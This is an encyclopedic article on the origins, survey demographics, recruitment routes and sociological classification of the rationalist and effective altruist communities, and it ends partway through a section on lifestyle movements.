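# The social life of the rationalist and effective altruist communities

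## Where the two communities came from

The rationalist community is a network of people, online and in person, that formed around the website LessWrong and a handful of related blogs. Its members try to reason better than people ordinarily do, and many of them believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out what helps others most, then donate or choose careers accordingly. The first rationalists met on internet forums and later clustered in the San Francisco Bay Area. EA took shape in the late 2000s, much of it at Oxford University. Plenty of people belong to both, and the two communities supplied many of the people who built AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm.

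### The mailing lists

The rationalist community began on a mailing list that the Extropy Institute ran in the 1990s for transhumanists, people who want technology to lengthen human life and enlarge human abilities. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the list's members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager. Yudkowsky's main subject was the "singularity", the moment when machines smarter than humans begin to drive technological change.

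Smaller lists split off. The announcement of one, *LIST: Singularitarians*, invited subscribers in March 1999 to pool their time, brains, influence and money, and referred to "binding the Singularitarians into a community". The more important offshoot was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", the level of future technology that Yudkowsky thought most people could not discuss coherently. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), followed in July.

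The list argued about whether a machine with general, human-level intelligence would be safe unless someone took special care. Yudkowsky held that it would be dangerous by default. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes how an early subscriber was won over, then found that hardly anyone on the list could help with the problem because they were clever but reasoned badly. Exasperated by this subscriber's failure at a basic exercise in probability, Yudkowsky wrote a guide to the subject. On this account, the worry about AI came first and led to the project of better thinking. This is one person's memory two decades later, but the order of the dates supports it.

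*Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans 2023) traces rationalism, cryptocurrency, EA and modern thinking about AI back to the extropians list. The rationalist community came directly out of the list, but EA also came from academic moral philosophy, which had nothing to do with it.

### Biases, Bayes and the blogs

Hanson opened the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and Bostrom among the contributors. The title refers to cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement that most people repeatedly make in the same direction. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman had spent decades cataloguing examples.

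The rationalists' favourite corrective is Bayesian updating, a rule for how far a new piece of evidence should move a belief. Suppose that one parcel in a hundred at a depot holds something broken. Broken parcels rattle eight times in ten; intact ones rattle one time in ten. A clerk picks up a parcel and hears a rattle. How likely is breakage? Most people guess high, because they attend to the rattle and forget how rare breakage is (psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect). But out of 1,000 parcels 10 are broken, and 8 of those rattle, while 990 are intact, and 99 of those rattle. So 8 of the 107 rattling parcels are broken, or about 7.5 per cent. The rattle should lift the clerk's belief from 1 per cent to 7.5 per cent and no further. In general form:

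P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis (the parcel is broken) and E is the evidence (it rattles). P(H) is the "prior", the probability of H before seeing the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability afterwards. Few people work through the formula in daily life, but rationalists took from it the habit of holding beliefs in degrees and shifting them by an amount that fits the evidence.

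In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias over whether an AI might improve itself so fast that it left humanity behind almost at once, a scenario nicknamed "foom". In February 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, starting it with his own posts, and on 5 March he opened posting to other users. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky's essays of 2006 to 2009, which readers call the Sequences, became the community's main shared text. They treat rationality as two skills: reaching true beliefs ("epistemic" rationality) and acting to get what one wants ("instrumental" rationality).

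The next recruiting tool was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015. In the novel, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry runs experiments on magic. The chapters pointed readers to LessWrong, and several of MIRI's larger donors first heard of the institute through the story.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) tried to teach all this in person. It grew out of summer "minicamps" and took its name in May 2012. Its founders were Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch. CFAR ran about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, and in 2016 it announced that it would focus on people working to reduce the risk from AI. It also ran a small randomised trial with 50 participants. Surveys of the participants and their loved ones suggested that those who had attended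 a workshop were less neurotic and more confident in their own abilities. This is weak evidence that the workshops improved reasoning, which was their purpose. *My Recollection* is by an SL4 veteran who volunteered for a study of CFAR's methods, was assigned to the control group, and has avoided the workshops ever since so as not to affect the study's data.

By then the community had begun to drift away from LessWrong, its home site. On 13 February 2013 a psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander, already a popular LessWrong author, published the first post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Other writers left too, and much of the activity moved to local meetups. LessWrong declined, and a few users harassed others with mass downvotes until the moderators disabled downvoting in December 2016. A rebuilt site opened for public testing on 20 September 2017 and revived the forum. Alexander replaced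 Slate Star Codex with his present blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 21 January 2021.

### Effective altruism finds a name

The other line starts with "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), in which the Australian philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Nobody thinks the cost of a pair of shoes excuses a person from wading in. Singer argued that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, they ought to do it, whether the child is ten yards away or on another continent. People in rich countries can save distant children by giving money, so he concluded they should give much more than they do. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, credits the thought experiment with helping to inspire the Oxford students who founded EA.

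GiveWell, which two former hedge-fund analysts started in the United States in 2007, helps donors decide where to give by comparing charities on the strength of their evidence and what each dollar achieves. Its top charities hand out bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A, and pay families to vaccinate their babies (Olvera 2026, *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*). Singer cites GiveWell's own running total of 1.4 billion dollars directed to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, which works out at roughly 4,100 dollars a life. The number of lives is projected from studies of the programmes, because prevented deaths cannot be counted directly.

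The philosopher Toby Ord set up Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009 for people willing to pledge a tenth of their income. In its first year 64 people joined, pledging a total of 21 million dollars over their lifetimes. In February 2011 William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, and Ben Todd quietly launched a careers service called High Impact Careers. It was later renamed 80,000 Hours, roughly the number of hours a person works in a career. *Timeline of effective altruism* dates its founding to October 2011, presumably the formal start.

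The two projects wanted to hire staff, so they needed an umbrella charity, and it needed a name. The people involved also had no word for themselves beyond the joke "super-hardcore do-gooder". They collected suggestions in three columns, so a voter could combine "rational", "optimal" or "hardcore" with "altruist", "utilitarian" or "benetarian" and then "alliance" or "institute". "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA) won clearly. According to *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen people voted, on 3 December 2011; *Timeline of effective altruism* gives the date as 5 December.

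The founders expected CEA to be a legal shell with no public face and did not mean to name a movement. In March 2012 the blogger Jeff Kaufman, in *A Name for a Movement?*, was choosing among "smart giving", "optimal philanthropy", "efficient charity" and others, and leaning towards the first. By the following February he had added a note that the community had settled on "effective altruism". Singer's TED talk, which went online in May 2013, brought the phrase to a wide audience.

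### How the two lines met

The phrase "effective altruism" had appeared on the rationalist side years before the Oxford group used it. The SL4 wiki had a page headed "EffectiveAltruism" as early as January 2003. Its author, signing as Anand, compared giving 1,000 dollars to an AIDS charity with less satisfying uses of the money that might do humanity more good, and offered work on the singularity as the best example. Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" once in 2007 and has since declined credit for coining it. Ord read LessWrong, so the Oxford group may have picked up the term from Yudkowsky, but it may also have arrived at it independently.

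In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 per cent had first heard of EA through LessWrong. Readers who moved between the two communities found a familiar style of argument, because both leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, with everyone's counting equally. At a debate in 2015, MacAskill faced a hypothetical choice between saving a child from a burning building and saving a Picasso that he could sell for charity. He chose the Picasso, since the proceeds could save more children. Many people find this use of consequentialist reasoning repellent, and EA does not strictly require it. MacAskill later endorsed a definition under which effective altruists do as much good as they can without breaking other moral duties, such as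 duties to people close by.

AI became a shared cause of the two groups through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of the present. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as living ones, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some present choices affect whether they will exist at all. Suppose that ten trillion people might yet be born. An action that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million then saves ten million lives on average, which beats almost any charity working today. The result depends on two invented numbers, and sceptics object that nobody can estimate either. But anyone who accepts the argument will look for existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and the SL4 veterans had been warning of one, from AI, since 2000. Bostrom, who had been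 on the extropians list, by then led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He made the case against complacency about AI to academics and the technology industry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that began inside GiveWell, draws most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Rice's timeline for 2016 lists Open Philanthropy grants of $1,035,000 to CFAR and $500,000 to MIRI. Open Philanthropy made the MIRI grant even though its staff had recorded strong reservations about the MIRI research they reviewed.

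Location also shaped the communities, partly by accident. Galef (2013) explains in *A map of Bay Area memespace* that CFAR settled in the Bay Area because MIRI, its first sponsor, was already there. She came to think the region suited CFAR well. It had computer scientists who thought in terms of optimisation, start-up founders who tested ideas fast, and a tradition of hackers who were unimpressed by credentials and eager to build substitutes for established institutions. One of her examples was MetaMed, a medical research company that Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, had launched in February 2013 with other people close to the rationalists.

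The subscriber from the extropians list had also moved to Berkeley by about this time, into a group house (a home shared by unrelated adults with common interests) with another SL4 regular. At first he thought EA was not for him. Then EA organisations began to take over AI safety, and after about a year his attitude was "yeah sure, I'm an EA I guess".

### The organisations in late 2026

| Organisation | Began | What it does | Late 2026 |
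|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | Long a research institute on AI safety; since 2024 mainly public advocacy and policy | Active |
| LessWrong | 2009 | Forum on reasoning and AI; its operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs the Lighthaven venue in Berkeley | Active |
| CFAR | 2012 | Rationality workshops | Active, with a revised programme since 2025 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2021 | Scott Alexander's blog | Active |
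| GiveWell | 2007 | Research on and recommendations of charities, mostly in global health | Active |
| Giving What We Can | 2009 | Pledges to give 10 per cent of income | Active |
| 80,000 Hours | 2011 | Career advice, now with a focus on AI | Active |
| CEA | 2011 | Conferences, the EA Forum, support for local groups, and EA Funds, which makes grants | Active |
| Open Philanthropy | GiveWell Labs | Grants across health, animal welfare, AI and housing | Active as Coefficient Giving |
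| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Research on existential risk | Closed in April 2024 |

CEA has long been more than a legal shell. Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) puts its staff at 66 at the end of 2025, up from 42 a year earlier, and its operating costs for the year at 21.8 million dollars. The same report describes two years of shrinking participation after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor. In 2025 the number of people taking part in CEA's programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent. CEA is reporting on its own success here, and its participation figures count people who use its services, not everyone in the movement. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that CEA's head, Zachary Robinson, told a reporter at the EA Global conference in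 New York in October 2026 that AI safety now gets the most emphasis within EA, but that global health and development has for years received much more money.

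## Who belongs and how people join

Neither the effective altruism movement nor the rationalist community keeps a membership roll, charges a fee or requires an oath, and no office admits or expels people. The Centre for Effective Altruism can count the people who use its programmes, but nobody can count all effective altruists. Estimates of either group's size and makeup depend a good deal on who counts as a member.

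### Four tests of membership

People might belong because they call themselves members, read what the community reads, attend its events, or work in it. The LessWrong census, a voluntary online questionnaire that users of the site have run on and off since 2009, has questions relevant to all four. A meetup organiser who writes as Screwtape now runs it. The 2024 edition drew 279 respondents in 33 days.

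| Test | Question | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Are you a member of the LessWrong community? | 45.5% "yes" | 87.9% "yes" or "sorta" |
| Reading | How much of the Sequences have you read? | 41.1% all or nearly all | 90.4% at least some |
| Attending | Do you attend LessWrong meetups? | 16.4% regularly | 35.0% at least once |
| Working | Have you found a job or an employee through the community? | 12.7% yes | 19.0% yes or maybe |

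Everyone counted in the table cared enough about LessWrong to fill in a long questionnaire, so the shares among ordinary visitors must be lower. Some 27 per cent of respondents had written a post that reached the site's front page, a result Screwtape rejected outright because it cannot be true of users in general.

Only one census respondent in eight denied belonging to the LessWrong community, but fewer than half gave a plain yes, and the rest answered "sorta". Asked about effective altruism, 26.0 per cent said yes, 30.6 per cent "sorta" and 43.4 per cent no. The overlap between the two communities therefore depends on how "sorta" is counted. If those answers count as membership, 57 per cent of respondents belong to EA, compared with 26 per cent if only a plain yes counts. The 2023 census, with twice as many respondents, gave a similar split of 28.2, 34.7 and 37.1 per cent.

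Self-description also misses people who share the community's habits and friends but dislike its label. In *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), Screwtape invited readers who think of themselves as "more just rationalist adjacent" to take part, partly because they make a useful control group.

Reading connects far more people to the communities, but more loosely. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 readers of Scott Alexander's blog, about twenty times the number who answered the 2024 LessWrong census. Many of them never comment, and those who do are a poor guide to the rest. Alexander expected readers to favour harsh sentences because commenters on posts about crime call for ever harsher punishment, but 86 per cent of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66 per cent would give a ten-time offender a month or less. According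 to *2022 Survey Results*, 88 of the 186 people who took that year's LessWrong census had also taken the Astral Codex Ten survey. They made up nearly half of the census respondents but only about one in eighty of the blog survey's 7,341.

If membership is defined by attendance, the group is much smaller. In the 2023 census, 12.2 per cent said that meeting other members in person was part of their everyday life "all the time", and another 14.8 per cent said "sometimes". Most respondents (82.5 per cent) had never spent even a few days among the Californian rationalists. Accounts set in Berkeley therefore describe a minority, though one that includes much of the community's paid staff. Defining membership by attendance also excludes devoted readers in towns without a meetup, and may include members' partners who have little interest in the community.

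Working in the community is the narrowest test of membership. In the 2024 census, only 34 people had definitely found a job or an employee through LessWrong. The same test would exclude most donors from effective altruism, although the movement began with them. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* puts the organisation's donors and pledgers at roughly 20,000, far more people than EA organisations employ.

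### Who answers the surveys

The main source on effective altruists is the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs every year or two. Anyone who thinks it worthwhile can take it online. The 2024 edition had 2,078 respondents, of whom 29.4 per cent came through a direct email, 18.5 per cent through 80,000 Hours and 14.6 per cent through Astral Codex Ten. Weighting the sample to match the population can't correct for this uneven recruitment, because nobody knows the population's makeup. The survey team suspects that less engaged people are especially likely to be missing. Turnout has also dropped, with 3,245 people answering the question on gender in 2022 and 1,916 in 2024.

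Turnout for the LessWrong census depends even more on publicity. It had 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. Screwtape attributed the 2024 drop largely to a busy December, which left less time to advertise the census. Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, emails its survey to every subscriber.

| | EA Survey 2024 | LessWrong census 2023 | Astral Codex Ten survey 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
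| Respondents | 2,078 | 558 | 5,975 |
| Men | 68.8% by gender | 75.6% by gender; 89.3% by sex at birth | 87.8% by sex |
| White | 75.0% | 78.9%, not counting Hispanic | 86.8% |
| Mean age | 32.4 | 30.5 | 37.6 |
| Politics | 70% left, 11.9% centre, 7.3% libertarian, 4.5% right | 32.3% liberal, 25.2% libertarian, 22.3% social democrat, 2.0% conservative | 65% Democratic, 10% Republican, 22% other parties |

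Some of the differences come from how the questions were worded. LessWrong looks closer to either the EA Survey or the blog depending on whether one compares gender or sex at birth, because 5.9 per cent of census respondents were trans women and 5.4 per cent were non-binary. The blog's mean age is approximate because Alexander rounded ages to the nearest ten years before releasing the data, to protect respondents' anonymity.

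Screwtape's *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025) compares readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten with a large survey of American adults. Among the readers, 50.6 per cent held a graduate or professional degree and 77 per cent had no religion, against 14.3 per cent and 27 per cent of the Americans. The comparison is rough, and Screwtape warned that a language model wrote much of the code. The surveys also asked different questions about AI. The American survey asked about AI taking people's jobs, and 68 per cent were somewhat or extremely worried. The ACX survey asked about existential risk, and 43 per cent were, so these figures don't show that the readers worried less about AI.

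The EA Survey, which has the longest run of comparable answers, shows that the movement is growing older. The mean age was 27.4 in 2014 and 32.4 in 2024. Undergraduates made up 17.7 per cent of respondents in 2020 and 9.4 per cent in 2024. Effective altruists come disproportionately from elite universities. Of the 1,652 respondents who named a university, almost 30 per cent had attended one of the world's top 25 and almost 80 per cent one of the top 200. Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard were the most common, partly because the movement has put more effort into recruiting there. The share of women is higher among people who joined recently than among those who joined long ago. This could mean that the movement now recruits more women, or equally that women leave sooner than men, so fewer of the early ones remain to answer.

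The two communities differ more in diet than in politics. Among EA respondents, 25.5 per cent were vegan, 20.3 per cent were vegetarian, 24.1 per cent ate less meat and 25.4 per cent ate everything. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 17.0 per cent of respondents were vegan or vegetarian, and half had no restriction on animal products. The communities differ less in moral theory, since 63.9 per cent of the LessWrong respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism.

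The mean IQ of 135.4 in the 2023 census deserves no weight. Only 137 of the 558 respondents gave a score, and people with high scores are more likely to have taken a test, remembered the result and reported it. The 2025 census may improve on some of this. Screwtape kept it open until early January 2026 and planned an analysis for late that month, but by mid-2026 *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of such posts, listed no results.

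### How people arrive

Effective altruists in the 2024 survey most often first heard of the movement from someone they knew (17.9 per cent), from 80,000 Hours (15.8 per cent) or from a book, article or blog post (12.7 per cent). Peter Singer and William MacAskill were the authors they named most. Fewer first heard of it from a podcast, and half of the people who named a podcast named Sam Harris's *Making Sense*. Three respondents first heard of it through articles about FTX or its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

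The survey team read 1,196 written answers to work out how often the movement had deliberately recruited people. It had done so in 31.2 per cent of cases, through an advertisement, a student group or a talk. In another 24.0 per cent, people had come across something that effective altruists had made, for example by searching for "effective careers". The remaining 44.8 per cent had heard about EA some other way, such as from a friend or a newspaper.

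In 2014, LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, supplied 39.1 per cent of introductions to effective altruism, more than any other source. (An older tally gave 31 per cent, presumably because it grouped the answers differently.) By 2024 its share had fallen to single digits. Over the same decade, the share from 80,000 Hours, a careers service, rose from between 3 and 5 per cent to almost 16 per cent. Among the newest joiners it is 24.6 per cent.

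Rationalists still find the community mostly through reading. In the 2023 census, the most common route was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, at 28.5 per cent, followed by Alexander's blogs at 16.3 per cent and friends at 11.1 per cent. The novel was still first in 2024, at 21.9 per cent, nine years after its last chapter. Even among newcomers of the past year, eight had come through the novel, compared with nine through the blogs. About one respondent in twenty came through EA websites.

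The ways people find EA help to perpetuate the demographic makeup that the surveys describe. Men were almost three times as likely as women to have found EA through Astral Codex Ten (9.9 against 3.4 per cent), which is unsurprising because nearly nine-tenths of the blog's readers are male. About a quarter of women had first heard of EA from a personal contact, against 15.2 per cent of men. Respondents who were not white were more likely than white respondents to have found EA through 80,000 Hours (22.4 against 13.4 per cent).

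All these shares are distorted by how people reach the EA Survey, most clearly in the case of 80,000 Hours. It both introduces people to EA and sends people to the survey, so its followers are probably over-represented among respondents, which inflates its apparent importance as a recruiter. When the survey team excluded everyone whom 80,000 Hours had sent, its share of first contacts fell from 15.8 to 11.5 per cent.

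The size of the effect follows from a weighted average:

s = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Of the survey's respondents, 18.5 per cent came to it through 80,000 Hours. Across all respondents, 15.8 per cent had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, compared with 11.5 per cent of those it had not sent to the survey. These figures imply a share of about 35 per cent among those it had sent, three times the share among other respondents. The gap was wider for Astral Codex Ten. The blog had introduced 8.4 per cent of all respondents to EA, but only 4.6 per cent of those it had not sent to the survey and roughly 31 per cent of those it had.

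The 11.5 per cent figure is too low because it leaves out all followers of 80,000 Hours, who are effective altruists too. Including too many of them would make it too high. The true figure depends on their share of the whole movement (w), which nobody knows. If they were a tenth of it, the figure would be about 13.8 per cent. The order of the leading routes is fairly safe, since the correction only moves 80,000 Hours from second place to third.

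### Friends and conversion

Sociologists have a standard account of how people go from hearing about a movement to joining it. In "Becoming a World-Saver" (1965), John Lofland and Rodney Stark described how people joined a small millenarian sect on the American West Coast, later identified as the first American outpost of the Unification Church. They listed seven conditions for joining, each of which shrinks the pool of possible converts.

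In Lofland and Stark's model of conversion, a future convert lives with acute and lasting tension, thinks about problems in religious terms, and has become a seeker because the ordinary churches offer no relief. This person meets the group at a turning point, such as a move, a lost job or the end of a degree, and has or forms a bond of affection with a member. Ties to people outside the group are weak or fall away. Intensive daily contact with members then turns a "verbal convert", who professes the beliefs without doing much about them, into a "total convert", who gives their life to the group. David Snow and Cynthia Phillips (1980) tested the model on American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, and found strong support only for the bonds with members and the intensive contact.

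The EA Survey fits parts of this model, though it was not designed to test it and has no data on tension. Respondents first got involved at a median age of 24, when many people are finishing a degree or choosing a career, and an organisation that gives career advice will meet them at that turning point. People who searched online for "effective careers" were seekers of a sort, though they were looking for useful work more than salvation.

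The evidence that friendship matters looks strong at first. The survey groups respondents by self-reported engagement, which is close to the old distinction between verbal and total converts. Among the highly engaged, 60.9 per cent named personal contact with effective altruists as important for getting involved, against 26.5 per cent of the less engaged. There were similar gaps for local and student groups (40.5 against 19.0 per cent) and for the EA Global conferences (24.9 against 3.3 per cent). 80,000 Hours mattered almost equally to both groups (62.1 against 55.8 per cent), and Astral Codex Ten mattered more to the less engaged.

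Yet enthusiasts make friends in the movement and go to its conferences because they are enthusiasts, so the figures would look much the same if friendship had no effect on involvement. How people first heard of EA is a better measure, since it comes before any involvement. Of the highly engaged, 19.9 per cent first heard of EA from someone they knew, compared with 15.6 per cent of the less engaged. That gap is about four points, against 34 for personal contact of any kind. Knowing a member at the outset makes little difference to how involved people become, so if friendships do matter, they are the ones formed afterwards.

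The model is least accurate about ties outside the group. About 70 per cent of EA respondents rated their comfort with bringing a friend to an EA event above the midpoint, and 53 per cent did so for telling others about their involvement. People who had cut off their old friends would be unlikely to answer this way, although people who had cut off everyone might not have taken the survey. Among rationalists, two-thirds of the 2024 census respondents had never been to a LessWrong meetup, and most had found the community through a novel or a blog. The model requires affection and daily contact, so it can explain people who moved to Berkeley but explains little about those who read the Sequences alone.

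Lofland and Stark studied people who had joined, as the surveys do. To show that friendship converts people, a researcher would have to follow those who made friends in the movement and then lost interest, and nobody has surveyed them.

### Do costly demands keep out the half-hearted?

In "Why Strict Churches Are Strong" (1994), the economist Laurence Iannaccone asked why churches that forbid drinking, prescribe a diet or demand odd clothes often do better than easygoing ones. He argued that because worshippers create a service together, it is better when others sing loudly and know one another, and lukewarm members can enjoy it without contributing. Strict demands put lukewarm members off and make life outside the church less inviting for those who remain, who then give more of their time to the church.

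A made-up example shows the reasoning. Suppose half the members of a group put in ten hours a week and half put in none, so the average is five. For each hour of average effort, a committed member gets three units of benefit and a half-hearted member gets one, so the committed get 15 units each and the half-hearted get 5. The group then imposes a rule that places the same burden on every member. If the half-hearted leave, average effort rises to ten hours and each committed member gets 30 units, minus the burden. A half-hearted member who stayed would get 10, minus the burden. A rule with a burden of between 10 and 15 units therefore drives out the half-hearted and leaves the committed better off, even if the rule is pointless in itself. If the burden is more than 15 units, the committed are worse off than before the rule. Iannaccone therefore thought a church could be too strict as well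 as too lax.

Effective altruism makes demands that seem to fit this theory, most clearly the pledge to give away a tenth of one's income for life. But screening works only if people make the sacrifice before they join, and signing the pledge requires no immediate payment. A student with almost no income can sign it and not have to give much until a decade later. Any half-hearted members who drop out will therefore do so after joining.

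*Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) found that only about 30 per cent of people were still recording donations five years after taking the 10 per cent pledge. Recording is voluntary, and some pledgers have written that they give every year without logging it, but Whitfield's surveys of people who had stopped recording found no meaningful sign that most were still giving. Whitfield estimates that the average pledger will donate about 100,000 dollars before retirement, whereas someone earning 60,000 dollars a year who kept the pledge for 35 years would give 210,000. An earlier evaluation had concluded that donations per pledger held steady or grew over time. The newer data contradicted that, and the evaluation for 2025 found that people drop out faster still.

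Two other findings fit Iannaccone's theory better. According to Giving What We Can, people who take a trial pledge, a temporary commitment, before signing up for life stay much longer than the average pledger. They have felt the cost before making the promise, as screening requires, though a year or two of giving may also simply form a habit. *GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, an outside estimate, found that people who pledged early give more than those who pledged later, and attributes this to the zeal of those who joined when the movement was small. That is plausible, but early pledgers are also further on in their careers and probably earn more. In data from the 2018 EA Survey, pledgers earning over 100,000 dollars were far more likely to keep the promise than those earning under 30,000, while age and date of joining made no difference. A tenth of a small salary is harder to give up, so the pledge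 selects for income as well as commitment.

Dietary restriction is a closer match to the demands of strict churches, because it requires a daily sacrifice that other people can see. But it isn't a condition of membership, since a quarter of EA respondents eat everything. Its popularity also doesn't show that the movement changed anyone's habits. People who already worry about farmed animals have an obvious reason to take an interest in EA, and data on members' current diets can't distinguish those who arrived vegan from those who became vegan after joining. Rationalists face almost no expectation to restrict their diet or to donate. Among those who answered the donation question in the 2023 LessWrong census, the median amount given in the past year was 100 dollars.

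Changing career is the heaviest demand and the one that best separates highly engaged members from the rest. Among highly engaged respondents, 42.4 per cent said that working full time on an important cause was their main way of doing good, against 11.7 per cent of the less engaged, who were more likely to rely on giving money (37.8 against 17.4 per cent). The contrast is partly circular, because working for an EA organisation is one of the criteria for high engagement. Unlike a ban on alcohol in one of Iannaccone's churches, a job at an EA organisation also brings a salary, colleagues and some standing in the movement, so it could attract the half-hearted as easily as it repels them.

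The longest-standing members are the least satisfied with the EA community, the opposite of what would be expected if its demands had selected for people who suited it. Respondents who joined before 2010 rated their satisfaction at 6.25 out of 10 on average, against 7.55 for those who joined in 2024, although the early group is small and its answers vary widely. Rethink Priorities found in follow-up surveys that overall satisfaction fell after FTX collapsed but stayed generally positive. Highly engaged respondents were more likely than less engaged ones to say that EA had improved their mental health (39.9 against 32.9 per cent), and also more likely to say that it had harmed it (18.3 against 8.9 per cent).

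In the 2024 survey, 85.9 per cent of respondents thought it likely that they would still be involved in three years' time, and 4.7 per cent thought it unlikely. The survey did not include people who had already left. Staying involved is also a much lighter commitment than keeping a pledge, since a person can stop donating and still read the forum for years. In Giving What We Can's records of what pledgers did, losses are steepest in the first years and then settle at between 2 and 6 per cent a year. People who pledged from about 2015 onwards have fallen away faster than earlier pledgers. The organisation has concluded that it should put more effort into keeping existing pledgers.

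## Tribe, lifestyle movement, epistemic community or religion: what researchers call these groups

Researchers most often classify the rationalist and effective altruist communities as tribes, lifestyle movements, epistemic communities or religions. Surveys can count the people who call themselves rationalists or effective altruists, but they don't show what kind of group these people belong to, which researchers need to know before they can compare them with anyone else. A scholar who treats effective altruism as a religion will look for conversion and ritual, while one who treats it as a field of knowledge will look at papers and grants. All four classifications can be partly true, because the people who proposed them were looking at different parts of the two communities.

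### Tribe

Scott Alexander argued for the label "tribe" in *The Ideology Is Not The Movement*, an April 2016 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. He defines a tribe as any group whose members feel comradeship, tend to dislike rival groups and develop their own culture. Nations, religions, gangs, political parties and internet forums can all be tribes. Each has a stated purpose, such as electing a candidate or worshipping a god, but it also works as a social club, which may matter more to its members than the purpose.

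Alexander starts from the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, in which the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma. The boys came from similar middle-class Protestant families, each from a different school. The researchers split them into two groups of eleven, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. They planned to start a rivalry with contests and prizes, but the boys began trading insults before the contests started. When the Eagles won a game, they credited their prayers and blamed the Rattlers' defeat on swearing. The rivalry had produced this contrast between piety and swearing. Alexander thinks people mistake a result for the cause in the same way when they trace the hostility between Sunni and Shia Muslims to a seventh-century dispute over who should succeed Muhammad.

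The essay divides the life of a tribe into four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Alexander's account of the rationalists |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-existing differences | People share interests and habits of thought before they meet | Many programmers and mathematicians; more white men than in the population, and more transgender people |
| Rallying flag | A belief, event or activity brings them together | The Sequences |
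| Development | The group acquires jargon, heroes, jokes and manners | Words from Yudkowsky's blog; admired figures such as Anna Salamon; a favourite brand of meal replacement; agreement that cuddling is fine |
| Dissolution | Members lose interest in the flag, or never differed much from their neighbours, and drift off | Had not happened by 2016 |

The question of what a person has to believe to be a rationalist had bothered Alexander for years. Plenty of rationalists doubt that a singularity is coming, and people everywhere use Bayesian statistics. Under this scheme, no single belief lets anyone in or keeps anyone out. In his account, Yudkowsky's essays drew together people who already thought alike, they enjoyed one another's company, and a culture grew up around them. The many "sorta" members in the LessWrong census fit this well, because it is easier to partly share a group's friendships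 and habits than to partly pass a test of doctrine.

Alexander's essay also imagines an evangelical Christian whose friends, memories and hopes of marriage all depend on the church, and who then encounters a good argument against God. Giving up the belief would mean losing the tribe, so the believer has a strong reason to keep it whether or not it is true. Alexander does not apply this argument to the rationalists, but the EA Forum post *I want an ethnography of EA* applies a similar one to effective altruists. Its author wanted an outsider to identify which beliefs had "the greatest reason to persist without being true", and thought longtermism made this more pressing because it makes few predictions that anyone can check soon.

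The essay's evidence is thin. Robbers Cave counts against the first stage, since Sherif chose boys who were as alike as possible and they formed tribes anyway. The rivalry may not have been spontaneous either. The psychologist Gina Perry, who worked through Sherif's archive, described an earlier camp in 1953 that failed because the boys stayed friends, and argued that the staff at Robbers Cave had encouraged the hostility. Alexander relies on surveys of volunteers and the Myers-Briggs personality test, which he concedes nobody likes, to identify the traits that set rationalists apart.

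A bigger problem is that the model fits too many groups. Alexander applies it to atheists, deaf people, rap fans and video gamers, and it cannot explain why one set of blog readers went on to found research institutes when most do not. It also does not distinguish people who think alike from people who know one another. Among rationalists these groups are very different, since many who share the habits of thought have never been to a meetup. And many effective altruists follow the movement's stated purpose in deciding what to do with their money and careers, so the ideology is a large part of that movement.

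### Lifestyle movement

The sociologists Ross Haenfler, Brett Johnson and Ellis Jones introduced the term "lifestyle movement" in 2012 for movements that seek social change mainly through how their members live. One example is voluntary simplicity, whose followers consume less on principle. Members of lifestyle movements treat everyday choices as a tactic and work hard at being a certain kind of person. Loose networks do most of what a central organisation would do in other movements.

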